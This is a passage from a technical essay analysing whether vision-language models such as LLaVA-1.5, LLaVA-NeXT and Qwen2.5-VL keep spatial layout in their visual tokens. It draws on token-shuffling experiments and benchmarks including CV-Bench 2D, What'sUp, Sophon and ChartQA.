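The small losses under compression don't prove that layout is unimportant, since an averaged vector may still contain some of it. Whether it does depends on how the tokens combine content with position. Suppose that each visual token were simply the sum of a content part $c_m$ and a position part $p_m$. The average would then be

$$\frac{1}{576}\sum_m (c_m + p_m) = \bar c + \bar p .$$

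The position average $\bar p$ is the same for every picture, and the content average $\bar c$ doesn't depend on where the patches are. If a cup and a plate swapped places and the content parts stayed the same, the average wouldn't change, so it couldn't show which was on the left.

An average can preserve layout if some of the numbers in a token depend on content and position together. For example, one number might be large only when the patch shows a cup in the left half of the picture, and it would still be higher than usual after averaging. Either CLIP's 24 layers or the projector's nonlinear function could produce numbers like this, since both come before the averaging. The averaged vector has enough room for this information, because it has 4,096 numbers and recording which side of the plate the cup is on takes only one bit.

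LLaVA-Mini uses a weighted average instead of a plain one. It learns the weights from the tokens' contents and a two-dimensional position code, which Zhang and colleagues added to preserve spatial information. When both used pre-fusion, the weighted average scored 60.9 on GQA and the plain average scored 59.8.

Retraining also lets the model adapt, by extracting whatever layout information its one token contains or by relying more on likely answers. The retrained model's score therefore doesn't show which information the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 uses.

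Changing a model without retraining it has very different effects. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the visual tokens from the first four layers of an ordinary LLaVA-1.5, its scores on GQA and MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, both fell below 2 percent. A model that guessed from the questions would score much higher, so the removal must have disrupted the model as well as hiding the picture. Shuffling is also done without retraining, which makes the small losses it causes on most benchmarks more striking.

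### How far could CV-Bench 2D have fallen?

Shuffling the image tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on CV-Bench 2D by only 0.33 points. This would mean little if the model had already been guessing on the position questions, where chance accuracy is 50 percent.

The model's total score of 56.59 percent limits how well it could have done on these questions. Let $r$ be the score on the 650 position questions and $c$ the score on the 788 counting questions. Then

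$$\frac{650\,r + 788\,c}{1438} = 56.59 .$$

If the model was guessing on position, it must have scored 62.0 percent on counting. Other models' counting scores give some indication of how likely that is. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports 55.9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 63.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 68.3 for GPT-5. VLAA-Thinker-7B, a model trained to reason about pictures, scores only 47.0.

| Counting score assumed for LLaVA-1.5 | Implied score on position | Loss in the total if position fell to chance |
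|---|---|---|
| 62.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 55.9 (as Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 57.4 | 3.4 |
| 47.0 (as VLAA-Thinker-7B) | 68.2 | 8.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 probably did somewhat better than chance on the position questions, since otherwise it would have had to count almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which would be surprising. If it did, most of that advantage seems to have remained after shuffling, because a fall to chance would have lowered the total by several points unless the counting score also happened to rise. This would fit the idea that the tokens contain rough positions.

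The estimate is uncertain because the studies may have used different prompts and read the answers differently. In *SpatialThinker*, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B scores 22.6 percent on the position questions, far below chance, which suggests that many of its replies were not in the expected format. Other counting scores could be too low for the same reason. Some studies also weight position and counting equally in the total, but that would change the implied position scores by at most about two points.

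A stronger model would make the test much clearer. GPT-5 scores 94.5 percent on the position questions, and a model at that level would lose about 20 points in the total if shuffling reduced it to guessing. Researchers could run this test on open models such as Qwen3-VL-30B, which scores 92.1 percent, as long as they also moved the tokens' row and column numbers.

### What'sUp and Sophon

Benchmarks with only spatial questions avoid the problem of mixed totals. An influential one, What'sUp (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), shows the same objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on a table and then under it, so models can't answer just by recognizing the objects. Models did badly at first, and Qi and colleagues cite What'sUp among the evidence that models fail to understand left, right, above and below.

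Some open models now do very well on it. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, argue that these models may still not have learned to perceive positions in general, because photographs provide other clues, such as which arrangements are common. Their benchmark, also called Sophon, contains no recognizable objects. Each picture shows a pattern of 30 to 60 blue points and a red copy that a program has shifted, rotated, stretched or shrunk. A typical question asks which of two directions the red points should move to line up with the blue ones.

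The table gives accuracy in percent. BLINK Spatial is another set of questions about the positions of objects in photographs.

| Model | What'sUp, natural pictures | What'sUp, simple arrangements | BLINK Spatial | Sophon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.2 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50.5 | 40.9 | 68.5 | 47.7 |

Gazak and colleagues summarize the open models' scores on existing spatial benchmarks as 85 to 94 percent. That range fits Qwen2.5-VL well and LLaVA-OneVision roughly, but it does not fit LLaVA-NeXT, the closest of the three to LLaVA-1.5.

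GPT-5.4, a larger commercial model, scores slightly lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on BLINK Spatial, at 86.7 percent, but it scores 81.4 percent on Sophon, where the open models average near 50 percent. Untrained people scored 84 to 94 percent on most types of question. The open models also behaved oddly in ways their averages don't show. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions in one set.

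The models did badly even though the information was available inside them. Linear probes on several vision encoders, including CLIP, identified the direction of the change with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. The probes were almost perfect for shifts and size changes but much worse for rotations. Gazak and colleagues then trained probes inside the language models, at the position where the answer begins. In all four open models tested, these probes distinguished left from right with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, while the models' own choices between the two words were no better than chance.

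The language model could also make the comparison. When LLaVA-NeXT received the points' coordinates as text instead of a picture, its accuracy on one set of direction questions rose from 41 to 85 percent. With pictures as input, training on 1,000 examples raised its overall accuracy to 84.2 percent. The training changed only the first 27 of the language model's 32 layers, not the vision encoder. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models had the spatial information but failed to convert it into an answer.

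A model can have layout information and still score at chance, which limits what a shuffling test can show. Shuffling the original LLaVA-NeXT's tokens on Sophon would probably lower its score very little, even if its internal information depended heavily on token order. After the extra training, shuffling could lower the score by more than 30 points, so the same test would be far more informative. Running the probes on shuffled tokens would also show directly whether the information at the answer position came from token order.

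Sophon is weaker evidence that success on photographs comes from shortcuts. What'sUp keeps the objects the same across arrangements, so it is hard to reach 94 percent just by recognizing the objects. In the left-right experiments described earlier, removing column information from the encoder reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on photographs to chance, so the model was using real positions there.

Gazak and colleagues also report that probes on the encoder scored 48 to 62 percent on BLINK, while the full models scored 69 to 89 percent. They take this as a sign that the models answer from the objects and general knowledge. But a probe on the encoder has no access to the question, which specifies the objects to compare, so it would do badly even if the encoder contained the position of every object. It seems more likely that models such as Qwen2.5-VL learned to report the positions of familiar objects,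 and that this skill doesn't extend to clouds of points.

### Why charts lose so much

Charts are the clearest case of serious harm from shuffling. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision each lost more than 30 points on ChartQA, while LLaVA-1.5 lost only about three.

One explanation, as noted earlier, is that the newer models started with higher scores and so could lose more points. But a high starting score doesn't lead to a large loss on its own. LLaVA-OneVision started at about 61 percent on both MMVP, which asks about details of photographs, and MathVista, which contains charts and other figures. It also relied on the pictures to a similar extent on both, since replacing them with pictures generated from captions lowered its scores by 23 to 25 points. Yet shuffling lowered its score by only 1.3 points on MMVP but by 8.3 on MathVista, so the type of picture must also matter.

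The number of tokens is another possible reason. According to Tong and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT uses 2,880 visual tokens for a picture of 672 by 672 pixels, five times as many as LLaVA-1.5. A random shuffle therefore moves a token by 960 places on average instead of 192, and mixes tokens from different tiles. This could make the damage worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-NeXT's scores changed by no more than a point on MMVP and Q-Bench, which consist largely of ordinary pictures. Lee and colleagues also report only 729 tokens for LLaVA-OneVision. If that figure applies to their chart tests, a heavy loss doesn't require a very long sequence.

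Token order can matter when a question requires reading text. A patch is 14 pixels wide, so a number 40 pixels wide covers at least three patches. If each token described only its own patch, a shuffle could turn 2015 into 1520. Shuffling is much less likely to interfere with recognizing ordinary objects, since patches of fur still indicate a dog in any order. CLIP's layers may combine the digits into one token, but they were trained to match pictures with captions, which rarely requires exact numbers.

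Charts also require the model to match labels with values. To answer the question about lamb and corn, it has to find the value for each and subtract one from the other. A model that read every name and number correctly could still pair them wrongly. General knowledge helps little, because nothing about lamb suggests its price in a particular chart. But a model that has lost the layout of a photograph can still guess that the plate is on the table.

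Existing scores don't separate the reading problem from the matching problem. Shuffling didn't lower LLaVA-NeXT's score on AI2D, whose diagrams contain printed labels, but that may be because the model barely needed the pictures. Tong and colleagues found that removing the picture lowered AI2D scores by less than five points on average.

The answer format makes the losses on ChartQA more visible. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but it will rarely guess the right number in a chart. Suppose shuffling left LLaVA-NeXT guessing on 48 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, as the ChartQA scores suggest. On a yes-or-no benchmark where the model started at 66 percent, correct guesses would reduce the loss from about 32 points to 16, which is still far more than the model lost on any benchmark other than ChartQA.

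Training probably matters as well. Lee and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5's instruction data contained no charts, mathematics or diagrams, while the data for the two newer models did. Training on these images could teach the newer models how tokens in raster order form words, rows and columns. LLaVA-1.5 had much less training of this kind, so it may have had little of this skill for shuffling to disrupt. On MathVista, shuffling removed LLaVA-NeXT's whole advantage over LLaVA-1.5, leaving the two models at 21.7 and 21.2 percent.

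With its tokens in random order, LLaVA-NeXT still answered about a third of the ChartQA questions correctly, twice as many as LLaVA-1.5 did with its tokens in raster order. LLaVA-OneVision answered 58 percent correctly with shuffled tokens. Since these answers are hard to guess, many tokens must contain readable text, and some may already link a label to its value.

Milder shuffles could separate the remaining explanations. Shuffling tokens only within blocks of four by four patches would put the digits of a number out of order but keep the bars and labels roughly in place, so a heavy loss would point to trouble with reading. Moving whole blocks, with the tokens inside them still in order, would keep many short words intact but put labels far from their bars. A heavy loss there would point to trouble matching labels to bars. For LLaVA-NeXT, shuffling only within each tile would also show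 how much of the loss comes from mixing the tiles.
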